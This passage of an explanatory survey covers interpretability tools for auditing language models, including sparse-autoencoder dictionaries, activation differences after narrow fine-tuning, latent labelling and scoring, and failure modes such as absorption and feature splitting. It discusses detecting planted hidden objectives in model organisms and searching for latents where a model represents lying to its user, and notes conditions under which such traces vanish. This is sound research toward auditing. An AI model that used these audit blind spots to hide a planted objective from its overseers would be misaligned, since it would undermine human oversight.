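The atlas method ranked a latent for the objective first in all six runs, three for each altered model family. For the dessert brand, the passages that activated that latent included "Consider Lunaria Mousse". The method needs little new training once the atlas exists, which could matter a lot to an auditor with many models to check.

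The comparison with the baselines is less convincing. For the dessert brand on Mistral, the second dictionary was trained on 17,056 tokens, 59% of which came from transcripts of the planted behaviour. The baselines' 400 million tokens must have come almost entirely from elsewhere. The better ranking could therefore come from the training data rather than the atlas. Training an ordinary autoencoder on the same transcripts would separate the two explanations. The crosscoder would also have been a stronger baseline if Wu and Che had paired each altered Mistral with the original Mistral instead of Llama, which differs from it in many ways unrelated to the objective.

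The practical advantage is small too. With any of the three methods, an auditor would probably have found the objective by reading the top 20 latents, and the baselines' top latents distinguished the two kinds of transcript slightly better. More importantly, the ranking requires transcripts that already show the objective, such as ones praising Lunaria Mousse, and an auditor who has those can discover the objective by reading them.

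Wu and Che also subtracted the top six directions while the models generated text. At one strength, the planted behaviour still appeared in 59% of responses. At a slightly higher strength it disappeared, but some answers became generic. This is decent evidence that the directions affect the behaviour. The control responses didn't show the behaviour before or after the subtraction, so they can't show whether the subtraction damaged anything else.

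In unaltered Qwen, the second dictionary contained a group of latents about emergency powers, suspending media during unrest, and putting public order above individual rights. Nobody had planted these, so there was no known answer to compare them with. Wu and Che describe them as unusual only relative to the panel, whose four models all come from Western developers. If the panel had contained models more like Qwen, the atlas might have included these latents. The opposite problem, which is worse for safety, is that the atlas would treat an undesirable feature as normal if every panel model had it.

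### Subtracting activations after fine-tuning

Comparing a model with a retrained version of itself is much simpler, because an auditor can run both on the same text and subtract one's activations from the other's. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, starts from the original weights, so the two models usually still use similar directions for the same features. If the original activation is (1.2, 1.6) and the new one is (1.5, 2.0), the difference is (0.3, 0.4), so the feature along (0.6, 0.8) has become stronger by 0.5. Subtraction wouldn't work for Mistral and Llama, which have unrelated axes.

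Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, applied this to 33 model organisms built from seven models. Some had learned false facts, some gave bad medical or financial advice, some did not reveal a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. The researchers ran each organism and its original model on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and averaged the activation differences at each of the first five tokens. Averaging tends to cancel out differences that depend on a sample's topic and leaves any constant change.

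They interpreted the average difference by inserting it into a prompt and recording which tokens the model then predicted. For the cat-loving model, these included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". They also added the difference to the model's activations while it answered unrelated questions. When they asked the same model for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about cat coffee.

An AI agent built on GPT-5 received these results and could send five prompts to both models. It identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms. Without the activation differences, the best agent reached 39%, even with 50 prompts. The agent with the differences still reached 82% when it could send no prompts, so most of its success came from the differences.

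These organisms may be unusually easy cases. Minder and colleagues suspect that the constant change is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cake, a model can lower its loss by always representing cake. To test this, they took the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the difference and replaced it with the original model's values. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models they examined, while the loss on ordinary text fell in two. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data also removed most of the trace. With equal amounts of each, the agents could no longer reliably identify the aim of the fine-tuning, but the models also learned the false facts less well, especially a small Llama model. Broad chatbot training left little or no trace.

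A developer's normal training is closer to that broad kind, so the 91% probably overstates what subtraction would find after an ordinary update. Wu and Che's planted objectives also came from narrow fine-tuning, so subtracting the original model's activations might have revealed them without a dictionary. Wu and Che didn't include that baseline.

Auditors can also keep using the original model's dictionary after fine-tuning. Lieberum and colleagues put reconstructions from dictionaries for the original Gemma 2 into its chat version, and the loss rose only slightly more than with dictionaries trained on the chat version. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was less favourable. They speculate that fine-tuning mostly changes the strength of existing features and adds some new ones that have little effect on next-token prediction. If so, an old dictionary would do well on loss, the usual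 measure, but miss the new features the auditor wants to find.

### Comparing models from their text alone

All these comparisons require access to activations. Kempf and colleagues compared two methods that need only the models' responses. Both start with two models' responses to the same 1,000 prompts from real users. In the simpler method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of responses, and the researchers group similar differences and have the model summarise each group. In the other method, the researchers feed the responses to a separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, and use Goodfire's sparse autoencoder to find latents that are active more often for one model's responses than for the other's.

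They adapted the second method from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025). In that paper, the method produced valid hypotheses more often than language-model baselines when comparing several models at once, but did about equally well when comparing two.

Using two models and an improved baseline, Kempf and colleagues found that the methods' hypotheses were about equally accurate on new prompts, but the language model's descriptions were more general. When they compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the simpler method found that the newer one used tables to organise information, while the dictionary method found more vertical bars and hyphens, the characters that make up a table. Both findings were correct, as the share of responses with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. In a model trained on risky financial advice, both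 methods detected the harmful advice, but only the simpler one detected that the average response had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

For this kind of comparison, a dictionary adds little to asking a language model to compare the responses. Neither method read the activations of the models being compared, so this result isn't evidence against doing so. Kempf and colleagues also tested a Gemma model trained to assume its user was female. Neither method detected the assumption, because it never appeared explicitly in the responses and few of the prompts gave the model a reason to mention it. The researchers think access to the model's activations might have revealed it, but they did not test this.

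## Naming latents and searching the catalogue

Training a dictionary gives each latent a number, a direction and a threshold, but no name. Latent 9004 in a dictionary for one of Google's Gemma 2 models, for example, is just a set of weights. Nobody can search a million sets of weights for "deception" or "French", so researchers have language models write a short description, or label, for each latent. An auditor who searches a catalogue by topic is searching these labels, so a wrong label can hide the latent they need.

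### From examples to a label

Bills and others introduced the usual method of naming latents in 2023, originally for neurons. Researchers run the model on a large collection of text and keep the passages that activate the latent most strongly. Another language model, called the explainer, reads the passages and proposes a description. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published an open-source version for sparse autoencoders in July 2024. This version marks the active tokens to show the explainer what to describe. In one set of passages, the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", so a sensible label would be "idioms".

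For latent 9004, the explainer wrote "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". This label sounds as plausible as any other, but it misses what the passages have in common, which is informal French.

Giving the explainer more information doesn't seem to help much. EleutherAI tried giving it the strength of each activation and the output tokens that the latent promotes, and also tried asking it to reason step by step. Scores did not improve significantly, and the descriptions often became vaguer.

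### Scoring a label

Researchers score a label by how well it predicts the latent's activity on new text. In simulation scoring, a language model uses only the label to predict how strongly the latent activates at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Detection scoring uses an easier task, judging whether a whole passage activates the latent. For each latent, EleutherAI used 50 passages that activated it, five from each tenth of its range of strengths, and 20 random passages that did not. The score is the balanced accuracy. In a related test, fuzzing, some tokens in a passage are marked and the scoring model judges whether they are the active ones. The average of the detection and fuzzing scores correlated with simulation scores at 0.61. But the scoring model was very bad at recognising wrongly marked passages, so a fuzzing score is weak evidence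 that a label picks out the right tokens.

All these tests are too kind to broad labels. EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that activates on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose half of its activations follow each word, the random passages don't contain "stop", and the scoring model makes no mistakes. Detection would then give these results:

| Label | Activating passages accepted | Random passages rejected | Score |
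|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" (correct) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "stop" (too broad) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "stop" after "don't" (too narrow) | 50% | 100% | 75% |

The broad label gets a perfect score although it wrongly predicts that the latent activates on "bus stop". Random passages rarely expose this mistake, but passages chosen to be nearly right would. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) informally checked how often labels are too broad. They had language models turn labels into text-search patterns, then compared the matches with the latents' activations. Roughly half the labels were almost perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

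Another way to catch broad labels is to have a language model write new sentences that fit each label and check whether they activate the latent. When EleutherAI tried this, the model wrote sentences that did not activate the latent for a significant fraction of labels.

### Why the strongest examples mislead

Labels can also be too narrow, often because the explainer was given only the strongest activations. If the "stop" latent activates most strongly after "don't", its top 20 passages may not include "won't". EleutherAI compared labels based on the top 10, 20 or 40 passages with labels based on passages from the latent's whole range. The whole-range labels scored better, mainly because they also covered weaker activations. Some of this advantage came from the test itself, which also used passages from the whole range.

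Weak activations remain harder to predict even with better sampling, so an auditor has much less reason to trust the "online scams" label when the latent is barely active on a message than when it is near its maximum.

### What labelling costs

In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million latents for GPT-2, a small OpenAI model, would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It put the cost of earlier methods at about $200,000. Much of the saving came from cheaper scoring. At Claude's prices, scoring by simulation would have cost $96,000 per million latents, compared with $2,540 for detection or fuzzing.

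*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) gives a newer figure of $0.0002 per label with GPT-4o mini, or $300 for 1.5 million latents, excluding scoring. Simulation has become cheaper too. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) cut the cost of interpretation by 55% by simulating activity over segments of text. They spent the savings on a specialised catalogue of 1,758 latents related to pornography, politics, violence and terror.

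### An agent that tests competing descriptions

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also built an AI agent that tests and revises descriptions of latents. The agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the latent if the description is right and 12 similar ones that should not, then runs all 24 through the model. It scores the description on seven measures, including detection and fuzzing, looks at where the description did worst, and proposes a revision. After up to four rounds, it orders the original and revised descriptions by their average rank across the measures.

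This revealed the French in latent 9004. The top description after revision was "Informal French syntax and colloquial expressions in tech troubleshooting contexts". Detection scores differed only slightly, at 0.89 for the original label and 1.00 for the new one. The difference in activation between matching and control prompts was much more informative, at zero for the original label and 2.5 standard deviations for the new one. But two other revisions, worded almost identically to each other, scored 1.4 and −0.7 on the same measure, so a test with 24 prompts can be very noisy.

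If two different descriptions do about equally well, the agent reports both. For one latent, it reported "Coding snippets and equations" and "Terms related to medical research and methodologies". Having both labels is more useful to someone searching the catalogue than having one that covers only half of what the latent does.

The agent clearly fixes some bad labels, but the overall results don't show that its revisions are better on average. A revised description ranked first for 63.5% of latents when GPT-4o mini was the agent's model, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet, which the researchers tried on only 60 latents. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando interpret this as a consistent improvement, but each original label competed with up to four revisions. If all five labels were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance. The Gemini and Claude results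 are close to that, and with GPT-4o mini, the original labels came first more often than the revisions from any single round.

The agent costs $0.0061 per latent with GPT-4o mini, or about $9,000 for 1.5 million latents. With GPT-5.4, the projected cost is $0.124 per latent, or about $186,000. The actual cost may be higher, since the same projection for GPT-4o mini is a third of the measured cost. For now, it probably makes more sense to run the agent on the few latents an audit depends on than on a whole catalogue.

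### Query Lens

Some latents are hard to describe from the text that activates them. EleutherAI found one in a Pythia model that was active on punctuation and various function words, with no apparent pattern. But its direction promoted "she", "her" and "herself" as the next token. A label based only on the activating text would not describe this effect.

The standard way to find the tokens a latent promotes is the logit lens. It multiplies the latent's direction by the unembedding matrix, the weights that turn the last layer's output into a score for each token. This takes little compute, but it leaves out whatever the later layers add in response to the latent.

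Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, add these indirect effects. For each component in a later layer, they calculate a Jacobian, J, a matrix that gives how much the component's output changes for each small change in its input. If the latent's direction is v, the stream after that component changes by v + Jv. Suppose v is (1, 0) and Jv is (−0.8, 0.6). The total is (0.2, 0.6), so the logit lens would list tokens associated with the first axis, although most of the effect is along the second. With several components, the token scores are:

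output scores = Uᵀ (I + J_last) … (I + J_next) v

Here U is the unembedding matrix and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Dropping all the Jacobians gives the logit lens again.

Query Lens also finds what activates the latent. It starts with the latent's encoder weights, traces them back through the earlier layers, and scores each token by how much more strongly the latent should activate if that token replaced the current one.

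To test the method, Lee and colleagues listed the 25 highest-scoring tokens for each latent. For the input score, they found the tokens that most activated the latent in real sentences and calculated the share that were on this list. For the output score, they raised the latent's strength, found the 25 tokens this promoted most, and calculated the share that were on the list.

| Model | Input: logit lens | Input: Query Lens | Output: logit lens | Output: Query Lens |
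|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 11.7% | 39.3% | 12.6% | 15.2% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 2.1% | 21.8% | 6.1% | 10.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.7% | 14.1% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 3.6% | 21.7% | 8.3% | 9.4% |

The method improves the input lists a lot but the output lists only a little. For outputs on Qwen, simply setting the latent to a fixed strength and recording which tokens gained did almost as well, at 8.9%. Even the best lists miss most of the relevant tokens. The input lists also get worse in later layers, because the method has to trace the effect through more components.

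The Jacobians depend on the model's input, so a list of tokens from one prompt may not apply to another. Such a list also suits a latent for French better than one for "the user is testing me", which no single token expresses. Query Lens is probably most useful as a check on an existing label, especially for latents like the one that promotes "she".

### Sensitivity

Even with a correct label, an auditor doesn't know how many cases a latent misses. A latent labelled "harmful requests" may activate only on harmful requests but fail to activate on many of them. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured one part of this problem. They define sensitivity as the probability that a latent activates on texts similar to those that activate it.

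One test of a latent's sensitivity started with 15 passages that activated it, ten with the strongest activations and five sampled with a preference for strong ones. GPT-4.1 mini then generated ten new texts of the same kind, and the latent's sensitivity was the share of these that activated it. For a latent about watermelons, one new text described a pregnant woman who craved them. The prompt left out the latent's label so that a bad label couldn't lower the score. In early tests, including automated labels had made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some labels were too general.

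The main test used a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Most latents had high sensitivity, but even some with good labels did not. Of 1,347 latents with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth.

To check whether GPT-4.1 mini had written bad examples, human judges compared 62 of its texts that had failed to activate a latent with passages that had activated it. They rated 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the activating passages, compared with 83% of genuine activating passages. The failed texts therefore seem to be the right kind of text.

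Larger dictionaries had lower average sensitivity: 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million latents, compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for those with about 65,000. The trend held across seven types of sparse autoencoder. An auditor who switches to a larger dictionary to get more specific entries may therefore find that each entry is a less reliable detector.

These averages are probably too optimistic for an audit. Tian and colleagues excluded latents with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens and latents that often stopped activating on shortened passages. Only 2,061 of the 10,000 latents they sampled from the large dictionary remained. They could easily have excluded a latent for a rare, dangerous concept. The new texts also resembled each latent's existing examples, so a fraud latent that activates only on emails from supposed Nigerian princes could have a sensitivity of 1 and still miss every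 fake investment scheme.

### Searching for latents

Neuronpedia lets users search more than 50 million latents and other vectors in two ways. They can type a phrase such as "lying to a user" and get the latents whose labels are closest in meaning, or they can enter a passage, have the site run it through a model, and see which latents respond most strongly. An auditor can run both kinds of search by hand or through a programming interface, available since March 2024, so an AI agent could run thousands of searches and inspect the results.

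Searching with a passage avoids the problem of bad labels, but the passage will also activate latents for its topic, grammar and style. To filter these out, the agent built by Marin-Llobet and Ferrando keeps latents that are significantly more active on prompts with the concept than on other prompts, then has a language model discard irrelevant ones. In a test on language families, the statistical comparison left 2,453 candidates for the Romance languages and 3,394 for the Semitic languages, far too many for an auditor to read. The language model reduced these to 18 and six.

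### Searching texts by their latents

Latents can also serve as tags for finding texts. Jiang and colleagues, whose method of comparing models Kempf and colleagues adapted, did this with Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B. They ran each text through Llama and recorded every latent's highest strength in it. They then matched each query to the latents' labels and ranked the texts by the strengths of the matching latents.

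On six collections of 10,000 texts, this method generally did as well as or better than standard search tools at finding properties such as tone or reasoning style. It was particularly good at finding text that switched languages or repeated itself in a loop, which is hard to find by searching for key phrases. Using only the best-matching latent worked badly because labels were noisy and most latents were narrower than the query. An auditor looking for deception should therefore combine several related latents, perhaps one for excuses and another for false claims of ignorance.

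### A detector with readable records

Dugan and colleagues used labelled latents to build a detector of AI-written text whose decisions people can inspect. They adapted Gemma Scope dictionaries at four layers of Gemma 2 2B and labelled each latent using ten passages that spanned its range of activation strengths. A language model then used the label to predict how strongly the latent would activate on each of 50 other passages. The researchers kept only the latents whose predicted and actual rankings had a correlation above 0.7, and used them in a linear classifier.

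For each latent, the auditor gets a record like these, from a stricter version for academic peer reviews. A positive effect pushes the detector towards "AI":

| Label (shortened) | Label score | Effect on output | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "thorough" | 0.892 | +0.993 | 9,606 | 79,708 |
| Opening square bracket in a list or string | 0.866 | +0.610 | 7 | 22,541 |
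| "I" at the start of a sentence or after punctuation | 0.866 | −0.919 | 78,205 | 10,209 |
| "see" as a direction to look elsewhere | 0.867 | −0.836 | 42,744 | 755 |

With these records, a reviewer accused of using AI can see the evidence and dispute it. The square bracket looks like a formatting quirk of one set of generated reviews, and an auditor might reasonably remove it from the detector.

Dugan and colleagues tested whether the labels described what mattered by having a language model rewrite documents to remove only the property named in a label. They then compared the change in the detector's output with the latent's calculated importance. For the filtered detectors, the correlation was 0.80 to 0.81 on peer reviews and 0.41 to 0.62 on more varied text. The labels are therefore a good guide to the peer-review detectors but a rougher one for more varied text.

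Discarding badly labelled latents did surprisingly little harm. One filtered detector of AI-written text had an AUROC of 0.953 on text from unfamiliar sources, compared with 0.856 for a conventional neural detector, although it did slightly worse on familiar text. Filtering works here because many latents carry evidence that a text is AI-written. An auditor looking for one hidden objective can't safely discard badly labelled latents, because the only relevant one might be among them.

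### A search for one concept

Suppose an auditor wants to find the replies in which a model represents that it is lying to the user. The dictionary must contain a matching latent, its label must be good enough for the search to find, and the latent must activate on the lies. With purely illustrative probabilities, the calculation might be:

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| The dictionary has a matching latent | 0.8 | 0.80 |
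| Its label is findable, if it exists | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| It activates on a true case, if found | 0.6 | 0.34 |

The search catches about a third of the true cases on average, although no single step looks especially weak. I set the last probability below Tian and colleagues' averages because real lies may not resemble the latent's examples.

This average combines two possible outcomes. The auditor would have a 56% chance of finding the latent and catching about 60% of the lies, and a 44% chance of finding nothing. A more sensitive latent would not help in the second case.

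After a failed search, the latent is still slightly more likely than not to exist, at 55%. The chance that the dictionary has no such latent is 0.2, while the chance that it has one with an unfindable label is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The auditor should next search with example passages, which don't depend on the label. If that fails too, a probe might still detect the concept.

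## How learned dictionaries split, merge and miss concepts

Trained dictionaries usually don't have exactly one latent for each concept. Several latents may share one concept, one latent may combine two concepts, or a latent may miss some cases of its concept. Most of these problems come from the training loss, which doesn't reward matching the model's own features. The search for lies treated dictionaries more simply, as either having a latent for a concept or lacking one.

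### Splitting and composition

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, several narrow latents often replace one broad latent. This is called feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites a case that Bricken and others found in 2023, in which a small dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, and a larger dictionary had three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

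Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a simpler case in a Gemma Scope dictionary, where one latent activates on tokens starting with "l" and another on tokens starting with "L". They don't consider this a serious problem, because both latents are easy to find and some users will want them separate. But an auditor who wants both cases and stops at the first good match will miss the tokens that activate the other latent.

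To measure splitting, Chanin and colleagues fit a probe to the most useful latent, then to the best two, and so on. They score each probe by F1, which combines the share of its flags that are correct (precision) with the share of true cases it finds (recall). If an extra latent raises F1 by more than 0.03, they count it as another piece of the concept. The method works well but needs labelled examples, and an auditor who has those could fit an ordinary probe instead.

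Larger dictionaries also combine concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes as six separate features. A dictionary with six matching latents uses two of them to reconstruct "blue square", while a dictionary with a latent for each of the nine combinations uses only one. Both reconstructions are perfect, so a fixed penalty for each active latent favours the larger dictionary. An auditor looking for "square" would find separate entries for blue, red and green squares, but none for squares in general.

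Leask and colleagues looked for combinations like these in a dictionary of 49,152 latents for GPT-2. They trained a second, much smaller sparse autoencoder on the latents' directions to rebuild each one from about four simpler directions. The latent for Albert Einstein split into scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The parts of the latent for the Android operating system included Californian cities. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so many latents also contain something that this breakdown misses.

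### Absorption

Every dog is an animal, so a model that represents both concepts will have both features active whenever a text mentions a dog. Suppose the two directions are at right angles and each feature has strength 1. The obvious dictionary has an "animal" latent and a "dog" latent, and uses both for dogs. But training can find a cheaper one, in which the "dog" latent points halfway between the two directions:

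| Latents used for a dog | Reconstruction error | Penalty on number active | Penalty on total strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Animal" and "dog" | 0 | 2λ | 2λ |
| "Dog" with the animal part included | 0 | λ | 1.41λ |

The "animal" latent still activates on cats and horses but no longer on dogs. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. If 30% of animal mentions are dogs, a query using this latent finds only the other 70%. The misses are systematic, so the same query on a kennel's emails, where dogs might be 95% of animal mentions, finds only 5%.

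Chanin and colleagues first produced absorption in a toy model with four features at right angles. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. They then changed one feature so that it occurred only with another, broader feature. The broader feature's latent stopped activating when both features were present, and the narrower feature's latent absorbed the broader feature's direction. The other two latents were unaffected.

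The researchers then found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B. Latent 6510 in one Gemma Scope dictionary seems to detect words starting with "S", with an F1 of 0.81, but it doesn't activate on "short". Instead, a latent for that specific word activates. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for initial "S", about a fifth of the main latent's, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the "S" direction. Switching it off greatly weakened the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After the researchers removed only the "S" component from the latent's direction, switching the latent off had no significant effect. This is strong evidence that the "short" latent carried the information that the word starts with "S".

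The usual checks on labels would probably miss the gap. In EleutherAI's detection test, none of the activating passages would depend on dogs, and the random ones would rarely mention them. Tian and colleagues' sensitivity test would reveal the gap only if the new examples written by the language model happened to include dogs.

Absorption occurred in every dictionary Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those that used fewer latents per token. This may partly explain why Tian and colleagues found lower sensitivity in larger dictionaries. The true rates are probably higher than measured, because Chanin and colleagues counted a case only if the main latents did not activate at all and one other latent clearly dominated.

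An auditor can avoid some of this by using the latent's direction as a probe instead of relying on its activation. In the dog example, the model's activation is the sum of the two directions, so a reading along "animal" is still 1. In the toy model, the broad latent's direction also remained correct, and only its activation rule had a gap. However, a direct reading brings back interference from other features.

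Absorption can also mislead an auditor about what causes a model's behavior. Deleting the "animal" latent doesn't remove the animal information that the "dog" latent has absorbed, so the model might behave as before, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the concept.

### Merging

A dictionary can also fail to distinguish related concepts at all. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when a single latent for "fruit" becomes cheaper than separate ones for apples, bananas and pears. Suppose k kinds of fruit are active at once, and each differs from the shared fruit direction by a component of size α. Separate latents rebuild everything at a cost of kλ. A single fruit latent costs λ but misses the k individual components, which adds kα² to the error. The single latent is cheaper when

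λ > α²k / (k − 1)

For two kinds of fruit, this means λ must exceed 2α². With the λ of 0.0006 from one Gemma Scope dictionary, two concepts would merge if the part unique to each made up less than 0.03% of a typical activation's squared length. An auditor might care about differences that small, such as the difference between writing about a lie and telling one. On synthetic data, the formula predicted the point of merging to within 15% in all 30 cases. Real training also depends on how often concepts occur together, so the formula is only a rough guide to a particular dictionary.

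### Is there one right dictionary?

These problems would matter less if researchers could find the correct dictionary by choosing the right size. Leask and colleagues say the units of such a dictionary, which they call canonical, would be unique (only one such set exists), complete (the set includes every feature) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). The Einstein latent is evidence against latents in large dictionaries being atomic.

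To test whether dictionaries were complete, the researchers moved latents between dictionaries of different sizes. If adding a latent from a larger dictionary reduces a smaller one's reconstruction error, the smaller one was missing that information. If the error rises, the smaller one already had that information, which is now included twice. In a comparison of GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 latents in the larger one had no close match in the smaller, and adding such latents tended to reduce the error. One of them activated on the phrase "make sure", and on text where it was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose by 0.59, twice as much as the larger one's.

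Small dictionaries omit features, large ones combine them, and no size in between clearly avoids both problems. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing one that suits the task. They studied only two models and no dictionaries with millions of latents, but greater size seems unlikely to remove the incentive to combine features.

Dictionaries of the same size also differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared dictionaries that differed only in the random seed that sets their initial weights. They paired the latents of two dictionaries to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the same partner's. Two dictionaries of about 33,000 latents for a small Pythia model shared 42% of them, and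 two of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in the other eight.

Some of the unmatched latents capture real concepts. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865. The nearest available partner in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and a vague label about characters inside longer words. An auditor using that second dictionary would have had no entry for this concept because of the random seed used in training.

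Agreement between dictionaries depends on how they are built and trained. Older autoencoders with ReLU and an L1 penalty agreed more often, and earlier work on GPT-2 found over 90% agreement between smaller dictionaries of that type. Longer training also increased agreement, while larger dictionaries agreed less. The latents shared by all nine Pythia dictionaries tended to be those that activated most often, which makes the dictionaries less reliable for finding rare behaviour. Paulo and Belrose also found that Google used the same seed throughout Gemma Scope, so agreement between its dictionaries is weaker evidence than it appears.

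An auditor could find more concepts by training several dictionaries and combining their entries, but each extra run would take as much compute as the first. A concept that appears in only one run also isn't necessarily less real than one that appears in all of them.

### Good scores without learned features

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model could still label the autoencoders' latents, and for the larger models the labels scored about as well as those for the trained originals. Reconstruction was also similar. When the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, label scores fell almost to chance, so the scoring method was working.

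Latents from models with random weights can get good label scores, probably because those weights still preserve information about which token the model is reading. A latent that activates on one word is easy to label even if the model has learned nothing about that word. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activations were spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained models, as expected if features become more abstract, but stayed low in random models. A good label score is therefore poor evidence that a latent reflects something the model learned. An auditor can gain some confidence by checking that the latent responds to many wordings of the same idea.

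Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained models but restricted what the autoencoders could learn. In some versions, they fixed either the encoder weights or the latents' directions at random values. In another, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The restricted versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders, and 0.73 on a test of editing facts, compared with 0.72.

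These results seriously challenge the standard measures, though the movable version is less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature at right angles to that point. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a similarity of 0.6 is far higher than chance would produce, so these latents could have learned a lot.

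### Features with more than one dimension

Dictionaries assume that each feature lies along one direction, but some features need several. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points on a circle, in calendar order. If Monday is day 0, an ideal version of the circle puts day d at

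(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

Monday is then at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). Tuesday and Sunday both have a reading of 0.62 along the Monday direction, so a second number is needed to distinguish them.

Engels and colleagues count a set of related values as a multi-dimensional feature only if it can't be split into simpler features. They would treat latitude and longitude as two features if they vary independently. They also exclude sets of alternatives that never occur together and each have their own direction, as might be true of dog breeds. The circle of days qualifies because its two coordinates constrain each other and no rotation separates them.

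A sparse autoencoder tends to represent such a circle with many latents pointing to different parts of it, since representing a point with one nearby latent takes fewer active latents than combining two axes. Engels and colleagues used this to find circles by grouping latents with similar directions, rebuilding activations from one group at a time, and looking at the shapes that appeared. Among 1,000 groups for GPT-2, those for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on their measure of irreducibility. They found few other groups they could interpret, so it remains unclear how common such features are.

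The models also use the circles to do arithmetic with days. Mistral correctly answered 31 of 49 questions like "Two days from Monday is", and Llama 3 8B answered 29. When the researchers moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and set everything else to its average, the answer shifted towards the one for the new day. In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation. An auditor who saw only a separate entry for each day would miss the circle the models use for this arithmetic.

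How much is lost by describing the days of the week with seven separate latents depends on whether positions between the days mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" moved Mistral's activation towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this more thoroughly in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, about as far as irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Pushing the activation along the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted for a train, but pushing it in a different direction that separated early from late times changed the hour by one to two. The model seems to have seven separate states arranged in a circle. If so, seven latents would be an acceptable description for many audits, provided that the auditor also knew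 their order.

Quantities that vary over a long range may form curves. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied such a curve in a model that counts the characters in a line to know where to break it. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fits a helix to such counts. The helix explains 69% of the variation for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% when the range extends to 300. Training a model to follow an ideal helix more closely reduced its error in placing line breaks from 13.5 characters to 7.3, which suggests that the representation matters for the task. But training it to make the count readable by a simple probe reduced the error almost as much, to 7.9, so the helix itself may not be essential.

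### What no latent explains

A dictionary can also miss features entirely, and its reconstruction error gives little idea of how many. Korznikov and colleagues made synthetic activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder exactly 3,200 latents and the right level of sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance. But TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three, including the JumpReLU design used in Gemma Scope, recovered only 7–9%.

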